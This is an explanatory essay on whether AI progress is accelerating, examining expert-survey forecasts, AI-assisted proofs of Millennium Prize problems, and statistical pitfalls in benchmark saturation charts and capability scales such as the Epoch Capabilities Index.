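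The AI effect shortens any list of breakthroughs, but it can make recent progress look either slower or faster. If people downgrade an achievement at once, it never gets onto the list, and recent progress looks slower than it was. If the downgrade takes ten or twenty years, it mostly removes old achievements, such as reading handwriting or planning a route. The list then has fewer early entries, so progress seems to speed up.

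Writing the list in advance prevents both problems, as long as nobody changes the wording later.

### The tasks in the expert surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in spring 2016 about when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task can become feasible without anyone doing it.

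The tasks vary in how precisely they are defined, from folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee to giving "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite answer.

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks in February 2023, counting only those that AI had publicly achieved. The table compares his verdicts on eleven of the tasks with the years by which the researchers had expected an even chance of success.

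| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Yes |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | No |
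| Explain its own moves in games | 2026 | Yes |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | No |

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. The totals were close because errors in both directions cancelled out. The researchers expected AI to achieve the Angry Birds task first, but it had not yet done so, perhaps because few labs had much reason to try. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. AI would therefore have appeared ahead of schedule on a list with more coding tasks, or behind on one with more robotics tasks.

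He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where 0 is perfect. The researchers scored 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27. So the forecasts were about right on average, but they were of little use for predicting individual tasks.

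Another problem with counting tasks per year is that the forecasts were bunched. The researchers expected at most three of the 32 tasks in the first five years after the survey, at least 17 in the next five, and seven in the five after that. If every forecast had been correct, a chart would have shown a sharp acceleration around 2021 and a slowdown after 2026. Some of this bunching comes from a preference for round numbers. In the version of the question that Levermore used, the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks.

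AI has achieved more of the tasks since February 2023. Students now use chatbots to write history essays, and a lab whose models solve open research problems could surely match the best Putnam entrants, since Putnam problems have known solutions. That puts the Putnam task more than twenty years ahead of the 2016 forecast.

The theorem task is less clear, because its full wording requires the AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. OpenAI's 377 results suggest that the proving has become routine, but if people chose the problems, the task has still not been met on a strict reading. A video of a robot folding a shirt isn't enough to show that the laundry task has been met, because that task also sets a standard for speed.

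Whether a task counts as early or late depends partly on how the forecasting question was worded. In 2016, researchers who were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Others were asked how likely the same event was within ten years, and their median answer was 27.5%. If AI wrote such a song after ten years, it could therefore count as on time by the first answer and early by the second.

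Later surveys asked about the same tasks, but their forecasts didn't move steadily in one direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that researchers in late 2019 expected several of the tasks sooner than researchers had in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The expected date was earlier than in the 2022 survey for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also compares 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them.

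Yet in all three surveys by Grace and her colleagues, most researchers said their field had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it (67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023). Grace and her colleagues take this as a sign of acceleration, and it may be one. But the typical respondent had worked in the field for only five or six years, and so was comparing roughly the last three years with the three before. People also remember recent advances better. Steady exponential growth would also produce these answers if respondents thought in terms of absolute gains.

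### The Millennium Prize Problems

In May 2000, before modern AI, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven open problems in mathematics and offered a million dollars for each. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) explains that each had resisted every attempt for many years and marked a frontier of human knowledge.

Grigori Perelman solved one of the Millennium problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved.

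The third solution came ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

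Mathematicians and AI have solved three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but the official count is still one. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. Perelman put his proof online in 2002, but the Clay Mathematics Institute didn't award the prize until 2010. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute defends this slow process and looks forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof. A chart of proofs therefore already includes both 2026 proofs, while a chart of prizes won't include either before late 2028.

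What counts as solving a problem also depends on its wording. Mathematicians have sometimes made fluids behave strangely in their equations by adding outside forces that aren't smooth, but, as Quanta Magazine notes, the prize version of the problem allows only smooth ones.

### Early is not the same as accelerating

The 2023 survey added the task of solving one problem from a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". Researchers gave this an even chance of becoming feasible by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

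The Riemann proof probably doesn't meet this standard, because it took months of expert-guided work, as Torres reports. The Navier–Stokes proof may meet it, depending on how much OpenAI's staff steered the model. But a task is "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year, even if it doesn't meet this standard, so the forecast was almost certainly about two decades too late.

This shows that experts badly underestimated AI in mathematics, but not that progress sped up, since people who underestimate a steady trend are also surprised by how early things happen. To find acceleration, we would have to compare how many problems AI solved in different periods, and three solutions are very few for that.

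The two solutions in 2026 do look like a cluster. If three solutions had arrived at random times between May 2000 and December 2026, the chance of any two being within ten weeks of each other would be about 4%. This is some evidence that the solutions didn't arrive independently at a steady rate, though it is weaker than it sounds because the cluster prompted the calculation. The obvious explanation is that AI had become able to solve such problems. But we can't tell from the dates whether its ability jumped once, grew exponentially or grew hyperbolically, because any of these could produce two solutions in one autumn.

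Even steady progress can produce a cluster of solutions. Suppose AI's mathematical ability grows by one point a year from zero, and the seven problems require between 24 and 28 points. AI then solves none of them in the first 23 years and all seven in the next five. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose only very hard problems, so we might see many years without a solution and then several close together, whether or not progress accelerates.

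A problem's fame affects the timing too, because people with a new model are likely to try the best-known problems. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous minimum of 41.6%. A list that records only "solved" or "unsolved" would leave out this result, which came in August 2026, three months before the full proof.

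Further progress on a solved problem doesn't count either. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Navier–Stokes had already come off the list of seven in September.

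A more useful list would have many problems whose difficulty experts had estimated in advance, and would record every attempt, along with its cost and the amount of human help. Researchers could then compare how quickly problems of similar difficulty were solved in different years. The Millennium list has only four problems left, so it can add at most four more points to a chart, however fast AI improves. Once those are solved, the list, like a saturated benchmark, can't measure further progress.

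## Why do AI benchmarks seem to be solved faster and faster?

AI progress may be getting faster, but four other things would give the same impression. Newer benchmarks may test a narrower range of abilities, and charts may leave out benchmarks that no model has solved yet. Benchmark makers may keep only the questions that current models fail, and companies can choose which results to publish and train their models to do well on those benchmarks.

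A benchmark avoids one weakness of breakthrough lists because its scoring rule defines success in advance. But a long-run chart has to combine many benchmarks, and someone has to choose which ones to include.

### How the best-known chart works

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues published the original version of the chart, covering six popular benchmarks, in *Dynabench* (2021). They wrote that models once took decades to surpass human performance on a benchmark but now routinely do so within a few years. In 2023, Kiela and three colleagues added newer language benchmarks in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for the company Contextual AI. They noted that leading scientists and publications had by then adopted the chart as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* reproduces the chart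 with twelve benchmarks and data from 1998 to 2023. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) notes that a similar chart appeared in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

The chart puts every benchmark on the same vertical scale:

rescaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

On every benchmark, the starting score, which is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, becomes −1, and the human score becomes 0. If the starting score is 50% and people score 90%, a new model that scores 70% is halfway between them, at −0.5. If the starting score is 86% and people still score 90%, a new model needs only 88% to reach −0.5.

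All the lines rise by the same amount, so their average steepness depends only on how many years they take. The chart shows how long models took to solve each benchmark, but not how much they had to improve to do so.

The first model score and the human baseline also depend on decisions by the benchmark's makers. If they test only weak models, the next paper will seem to report a leap. If they underestimate human performance, models will pass the baseline too early. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. The best model initially scored 39%. Experts scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. A model that scores 65% has therefore closed either the whole gap between the first model score and the experts' score or only about three quarters of it.

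The lines on the chart don't get steadily steeper either. When GLUE, a collection of language tests, came out in 2018, its makers thought existing methods couldn't solve it, but models saturated it within a year. According to the Contextual AI post, models saturated its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says SuperGLUE took eighteen months, which would mean it lasted longer than GLUE. The post also says the much harder benchmarks that followed had slightly less steep curves, at a time when researchers were starting to test models with few or no worked examples.

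The clearest contrast on the chart is between three early benchmarks, which test handwriting, speech and image recognition, and nine later ones, which test language, mathematics and code. The two groups differ in subject as well as age. The later tests may have suited language models better, since a single model trained on large amounts of text can attempt all nine.

### Short benchmarks make steep lines

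A benchmark's span is the difference in ability between its starting score and its human score. Suppose AI's ability rises by one unit a year. A benchmark that spans ten units then takes ten years to solve, and one that spans three takes three. If makers release benchmarks with smaller and smaller spans, the lines showing scores over time get steeper even though progress is constant.

| Benchmark released | Span (units of ability) | Solved | Average rise per year on the rescaled chart |
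|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | 2010 | 0.10 |
| 2010 | 5 | 2015 | 0.20 |
| 2016 | 3 | 2019 | 0.33 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2021 | 1.00 |

Kiela's chart doesn't show the spans, because the rescaling removes them. Measuring a span requires a common scale for different benchmarks. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds one for robotics by combining 395,092 trials of 44 robot-control models on four simulated benchmarks, in which robot arms do jobs such as putting an apple in a drawer. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of success.

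Newer robot benchmarks cover a wider range of difficulty. The middle 80% of tasks spans about 320 points on LIBERO (2023), 410 on SimplerEnv (2024), 720 on RoboTwin 2.0 (2025) and 830 on RoboDojo (July 2026). A narrowing range therefore can't explain why robot benchmarks are solved quickly, though language benchmarks may be different.

How quickly a benchmark is solved also depends on how far it lies above the best existing models. LIBERO's median task has a difficulty of 1,024 points. RT-1, a robot-control model released six months before LIBERO, has an ability of 1,578, which implies that it would succeed at that task about 96% of the time. RT-1 never ran on LIBERO, so this estimate depends on how well the scale links the two. If it is roughly right, LIBERO was easy from the start, and it lasted a year or so partly because it took time for someone to test a strong model on it.

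### Leaving out the unsolved ones

Right truncation can create an apparent speed-up even if all benchmarks are equally hard. Suppose solving times have always been spread evenly from 1 to 15 years. In 2026, a researcher collects all the benchmarks that models have solved and works out how long each one took.

| Year of release | Years since release | Share solved by 2026 | Average solving time of those solved |
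|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 20 | 100% | 8 years |
| 2016 | 10 | 67% | 5.5 years |
| 2021 | 5 | 33% | 3 years |

Solving times seem to have fallen by more than half only because the benchmarks from 2021 that will take six to fifteen years to solve are missing from the data. Any that have already been solved took five years at most.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Survival analysis keeps these patients in the data and treats the time observed so far as a lower limit on their true survival time. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) calls this kind of incomplete observation right-censoring. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) warns that ignoring censoring biases the estimated times downwards.

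The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic problems that a program hadn't yet solved when the researchers stopped it:

share unsolved after *t* years = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *dₜ*/*nₜ*)

Here *n* is the number of benchmarks still unsolved and under observation when they reach a given age, and *d* is the number that models solve at that age. Suppose each row of the table stands for 15 benchmarks, one for each solving time. Models solve 3 of the 45 at age one, 3 of the remaining 42 at age two, and so on, which leaves 30, or 67%, unsolved after five years. Ten of those 30 came out in 2021. Nobody has observed them at age six, so the calculation leaves them out from then on. Of the other 20, models solve 2 at age six, which lowers the unsolved share by a tenth, from 67% to 60%.

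The estimate recovers the true pattern when carried through to 15 years after release, giving a median solve time of 8 years. A plain average of the 30 solved benchmarks gives only 6.3 years. A simpler check is to compare the share of each group that models solved within five years of release. In this example, that share is a third for all three groups, so there was no speed-up.

Both methods need a list of benchmarks that includes the unsolved ones. Kiela's 2023 chart included at least one unsolved benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, on which models still performed well below people. But Kiela and colleagues chose well-known benchmarks, so a benchmark that never attracted much interest was unlikely to be included.

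The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that benchmarks drop out for reasons unrelated to how long they would have lasted. This assumption is doubtful for AI, where researchers may abandon a benchmark because it is too hard or about to become too easy. The testing company Artificial Analysis now lists the four most popular benchmarks of 2025 as "legacy" on its page *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If companies stop publishing results for a benchmark once it is no longer popular, nobody will learn when models would have solved it.

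### Choosing questions that models get wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written academic questions released in early 2025. Its makers tested each question on several leading models before accepting it. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they accepted a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The first scores were therefore very low. The University of Sydney (2026) reports 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1, all of which had been used to filter the questions.

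Scores on a test made of questions that an earlier model got wrong can rise without any gain in ability. Suppose two equally good models each answer 40 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and 30 of those are the same questions. The test's makers try the questions on only the first model and throw out the 40 it gets right. The first model scores zero on the remaining 60, while the second gets 10 right, or 17%. If the second model comes out a few months later, it will look like an advance. The forum post *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading* makes this argument and gives Humanity's Last Exam as an example. Its makers filtered the questions with several models, which should reduce the effect because the surviving questions are then hard for models in general.

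An earlier benchmark, Adversarial NLI, shows how strongly a filter can change the scores. Crowd workers tried to fool a model with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kiela and colleagues report that in the later rounds the workers succeeded less than one time in ten. Yet leading models scored no more than 50% on the resulting questions, compared with over 90% on older tests of the same skill.

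Filtering out easy questions can account for a large first jump, but it doesn't easily explain why models reach the human score sooner, since the harder questions that remain should take them longer. On Kiela's chart, where the average slope depends only on the total time, a filtered benchmark should if anything have a flatter line.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly can also hide progress, because it raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and models answer 90% of the other 970 correctly. The filter keeps the 97 sound questions that models get wrong. It also keeps all 30 faulty ones if the models give the true answers, since these are marked as wrong. The faulty share rises from 3% to 24%, and a perfect model would score only 76%. This may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam.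 In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published evidence.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the exam by August 2026 was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. Chance differences between similar models could explain some of the rise from 8%, but hardly most of it, because the filter used up to six models from three companies. The best check would be to compare the models used in the filter with others from the same months.

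### Published results and leaked answers

Companies now announce most new models in blog posts and press releases, where they decide which benchmarks to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

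A company that shows only its best results will exaggerate its progress, even if every number is correct. Suppose a new model's gains across benchmarks follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company tests 20 benchmarks and publishes the five largest gains, the average published gain is about 11 points.

But if companies had always done this to the same degree, every year's gains would look too large, and progress wouldn't seem to accelerate. The selection has to get stronger to create apparent acceleration, perhaps because there are more benchmarks to choose from. With 200 benchmarks instead of 20, the best five would show an average gain of about 16 points. The data from Baack and colleagues cover only 2025, so they can't show whether selection has increased. They also leave out the longer technical documents that accompany many models, where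 companies may report less flattering results.

Companies can also be selective with leaderboards, which rank models by score. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark may have several leaderboards, often with different test set-ups and scoring criteria, and that many omit new models. A company can cite the leaderboard that suits it. It can also test many versions of a model and submit only the one that scores highest. If 20 equally good versions differ only through random error, the highest score will on average be nearly two standard errors too high.

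Missing records can also make progress seem to speed up. Kiela and his colleagues found many of the results for their 2023 chart on Papers With Code, a large public collection. Ott and colleagues estimated that it contained only about a third of all record-setting results. Their estimate rests on 14 record-setting papers in a random sample, so the true share could be from about a fifth to three fifths. They also cite an analysis that found some bias towards recent work. If early records are more likely to be missing, old benchmarks will seem to have lasted longer than they did.

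Models can also do well because they have seen the test. Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the web, and so in the text that language models learn from. In SWE-bench, a common test of programming ability, models have to fix real bugs in public software projects. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models given only a bug report can name the faulty file far more often in SWE-bench's projects than in others. This suggests memorisation, although models may know these projects well because they are popular. The same research estimated that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated scores severalfold.

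Leakage of test questions into training data could cause newer benchmarks to be solved faster than old ones. The models that first solved handwriting and image tests learned mostly from training examples supplied with the benchmark, whereas today's language models learn from much of the public web. Companies can also train on material that resembles a popular test without copying its contents.

If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks are solved so quickly, benchmarks with private questions should take longer to solve. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones, but four is too few to rule out a large effect. Contests with new questions every year provide better evidence. Leaked answers can't explain why Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad improved between 2024 and 2025. In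 2024, its systems earned 28 of 42 points, after experts had translated the problems into formal language and the systems had computed for days. In 2025, a successor earned 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants.

### What the saturation studies measured

The largest historical study, by Ott and colleagues, covers results up to 2021. It sorted 1,079 curves of record results over time, from 654 benchmarks, by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly continuously, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed almost flat before a late burst. The study included only curves with at least five records over at least a year, which excluded most benchmarks. Only about half of all the benchmarks in the collection had results from three or more dates. Few people therefore used the typical benchmark, and it was neither solved quickly nor remained unsolved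 despite long effort.

A flat curve can mean that models have reached the ceiling, that they have stopped improving or that researchers have lost interest, and the shape alone can't show which. Benchmarks can also look abandoned because the data ends. Ott and colleagues classed a benchmark as disbanded if it had no later results, and the number of disbanded benchmarks was highest in 2021, the last year they covered. They acknowledge that this is partly because later results hadn't come in yet.

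The number of language benchmarks also grew quickly between 2015 and 2018. With more benchmarks available, models will solve more of them each year even if each one lasts as long as before. The number of benchmarks solved is therefore a poor measure of the pace of progress unless it is compared with the number available.

Akhtar and colleagues compared their 60 benchmarks at a single point in time, and 23 researchers recorded properties such as age, size and who had written the questions. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, while multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers.

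One study found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This looks like strong evidence that newer benchmarks saturate faster. If 43% of benchmarks saturated in about a year and the rest kept saturating at the same yearly rate, around 94% would be saturated after five years, far more than the 54.5% the study found.

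But there are two other explanations for the small gap. One is that Akhtar and colleagues needed benchmarks with recent results from several models, which excluded old benchmarks that models had saturated years ago and everyone had since dropped. The old benchmarks in the study are therefore mostly those that stayed useful for unusually long.

The other explanation is the index, which measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, not how high they are. Suppose the best model on a test of 2,500 questions gets 4% and the fifth best gets 3%. The index is then 0.93 out of 1, which counts as very high saturation, even though the models failed almost every question. Some of the young "saturated" benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than been solved, as the paper acknowledges, because they were too hard for current models. The study is useful for choosing a benchmark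 today, but it can't show whether benchmarks are being solved faster than they used to be.

### Harder benchmarks that still fell quickly

The best reply to these objections is that models have caught up within a year or two even with much harder benchmarks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises benchmark makers to aim for starting scores between 0.1% and 10%, because a test on which the best model already gets 80% leaves little room for improvement. Following this advice should make benchmarks last longer.

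Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose quickly in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier early that year. Later in the year, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of the tier. Both models come from Anthropic, so this gain may be larger than the rise in the best score from any company. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75%, so Anthropic wasn't the only company to improve.

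In robotics, Yang and colleagues estimate that RoboDojo's median task is about 1,200 times as difficult as that of the earlier benchmark LIBERO. When RoboDojo came out in July 2026, the best model was expected to succeed at least half the time on 11% of its tasks. Four months later, the figure was 44%. Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when this share reaches 90%, which they forecast for September 2027. At the pace of progress before June 2026, reaching 90% would have taken roughly another nine years.

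The raw scores also suggest acceleration. On the harder version of RoboTwin 2.0, which varies the scene at random, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. Because this happened on a single test, neither differences in span between benchmarks nor missing benchmarks can explain it. The S-shape of benchmark scores can't explain it either, because a steady gain in ability raises scores fastest near 50%, and the best score was flat at 46%. However, the score may have stayed flat because few strong models were tested during that time.

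Training towards the test is also unlikely to explain some of the gains. GPT-6 Astra, a general language model with no robot training, ranked sixth of the 44 models. GPT-5.5, released five months earlier and connected to the robot in the same way, ranked 39th. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best specialised model. Anthropic chose to publish that result, but RoboDojo was only a few months old, so its tasks had little time to leak.

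Yet the solving times in robotics haven't steadily shortened. LIBERO lasted at most 12 months, SimplerEnv's two parts lasted 7 and 21 months, and the harder version of RoboTwin 2.0 lasted 16 months. If the forecast is right, RoboDojo will last about 14 months. An existing model could already saturate an easier version of RoboTwin 2.0 on the day it came out. A chart of these solving times would show no clear acceleration, although the best models were improving about ten times as fast by the end as at the start.

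### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that the speed-up would disappear with a different kind of data.

| Possible cause of the speed-up | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Shorter benchmarks | Scores of the same models on old and new benchmarks, to compare the spans |
| Missing unsolved benchmarks | The share solved within, say, three years of release, out of all benchmarks released |
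| Filtered questions | Scores of models from the same period that weren't in the filter |
| Selective reporting | Results for every major model on a list of benchmarks fixed beforehand |
| Leaked answers | Scores on new questions of equal difficulty, written after the models' training ended |

If solving times still shortened after all these checks, faster progress would be the most likely remaining explanation. More effort could also contribute, since a benchmark that fifty companies attempt will probably be solved sooner than one that only two universities attempt. To distinguish faster progress from more effort, researchers would need to record failed attempts as well as successes.

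The first check is the hardest to do for language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and notes that the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing. A model from 2019 scores near the bottom of most new benchmarks, and a model from 2026 scores near the top of most old ones, so researchers have to link the two through models from the years between. An error in any link carries over to the next.

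Even complete data on solving times might not show a real acceleration, because benchmark makers respond to progress. Yang and colleagues calculate that a robot benchmark released in September 2027 would need tasks ranging in difficulty from about 2,760 to 3,480 points to last a year at the current pace of progress. RoboDojo's median is 2,250. If makers meet such targets every time, their benchmarks will last about a year however fast AI improves.

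## Does the shape of the curve depend on the scale?

Progress across the same series of models can seem to speed up, slow down or stay steady, depending on the scale of the vertical axis. To tell whether the gains are growing, we need a scale on which one unit represents the same amount of capability everywhere. Nobody has shown that any scale of general AI capability has this property.

### Five models on three scales

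Suppose a company releases one model a year, with abilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each model takes a hard test, of difficulty 4, and an easy one, of difficulty 0. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The last row shows *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of each model's ability.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
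| Score on the hard test | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Score on the easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| *e* to the power of ability | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 |

On the hard test, the yearly gains are 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, so progress seems to accelerate. On the easy test, they are 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, so progress seems to be slowing. The last row grows exponentially. The models are in the same order in every row.

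The numbers from 0 to 4 in the first row are also readings on a scale, and someone had to decide how far apart to put them, so the row doesn't establish that progress was steady.

Statisticians call a scale with equal steps, such as Celsius, an interval scale. Changing its zero or its unit doesn't affect how gains compare. If water warms from 10 to 20 to 40 °C, it goes from 50 to 68 to 104 °F, and on both scales the second rise is twice the first. Percentage growth, however, depends on where zero is. The Celsius reading doubles each time, while the Fahrenheit reading grows by 36% and then by 53%, so the same warming appears exponential in Celsius and faster than exponential in Fahrenheit. Claims about percentage growth or doubling times therefore need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, such as length or the Kelvin scale.

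A benchmark score measures the number of correct answers on a ratio scale, since a score of 20% means twice as many correct answers as 10%. But people use the score to judge abilities such as mathematical ability, and a model that scores zero on a hard test may still know a lot of mathematics.

### How the ECI is calculated

Averaging scores across tests can't separate good models from easy tests. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes how they developed item response theory to distinguish ability from test difficulty. The method estimates both at once from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts this to AI by treating each benchmark as a single question with partial credit. Its formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is

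score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. If they are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%.

The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises as models become more capable. It is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level but none elsewhere. Spreading the same number of questions across very different difficulties covers a wider range but gives noisier results.

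The last term, σ, is the link function, which converts the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0 and 100%. The ECI uses the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The test scores in the table above come from the same function, with a slope of 1.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original analysis used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capabilities to follow any particular curve over time.

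The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The original analysis fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on this scale but at least a third higher on the original one, so percentage growth in the ECI is meaningless.

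Epoch AI does treat the ECI as an interval scale. It describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Whether that is true depends on the link function, as we can see by solving the formula for capability:

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 95% to 98%, because each multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. If the link were a straight line, the first rise would count for about eight times as much as the second.

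*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried such a line, cut off at 0 and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well, so the data don't favor either. In chess, by contrast, rating systems switched from a link derived from the bell curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old link predicted.

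Even unlimited data couldn't settle the size of the intervals. Let *A* be *e* to the power of *C*, and *B* be *e* to the power of *D*. The formula then becomes

score = *A*ᵅ / (*A*ᵅ + *B*ᵅ)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, but the abilities of the five models are now 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, so steady progress has become exponential. Both versions are legitimate. With a slope of 1, adding one unit to *C* multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7, and doubling *A* doubles the odds.

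The ECI also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all share one shape. If each benchmark could have its own, we could use the scores to rank the models but not to measure the distances between them.

### Two arguments about the vertical axis

In 2026, two forum posts argued that people read too much into the shape of these curves. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, described the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule. The choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, for example, had 300 problems, so a model that gained 20 percentage points had solved 60 more of them. It might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have learned one skill that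 60 similar problems required. Finding out which requires looking at the problems themselves.

Combining benchmarks may not cancel out such distortions. Lizka suggested that because benchmarks have so much in common, 20 that show the same trend might provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones. Lizka was more comfortable with quantities that have natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI or how much profit an AI agent makes.

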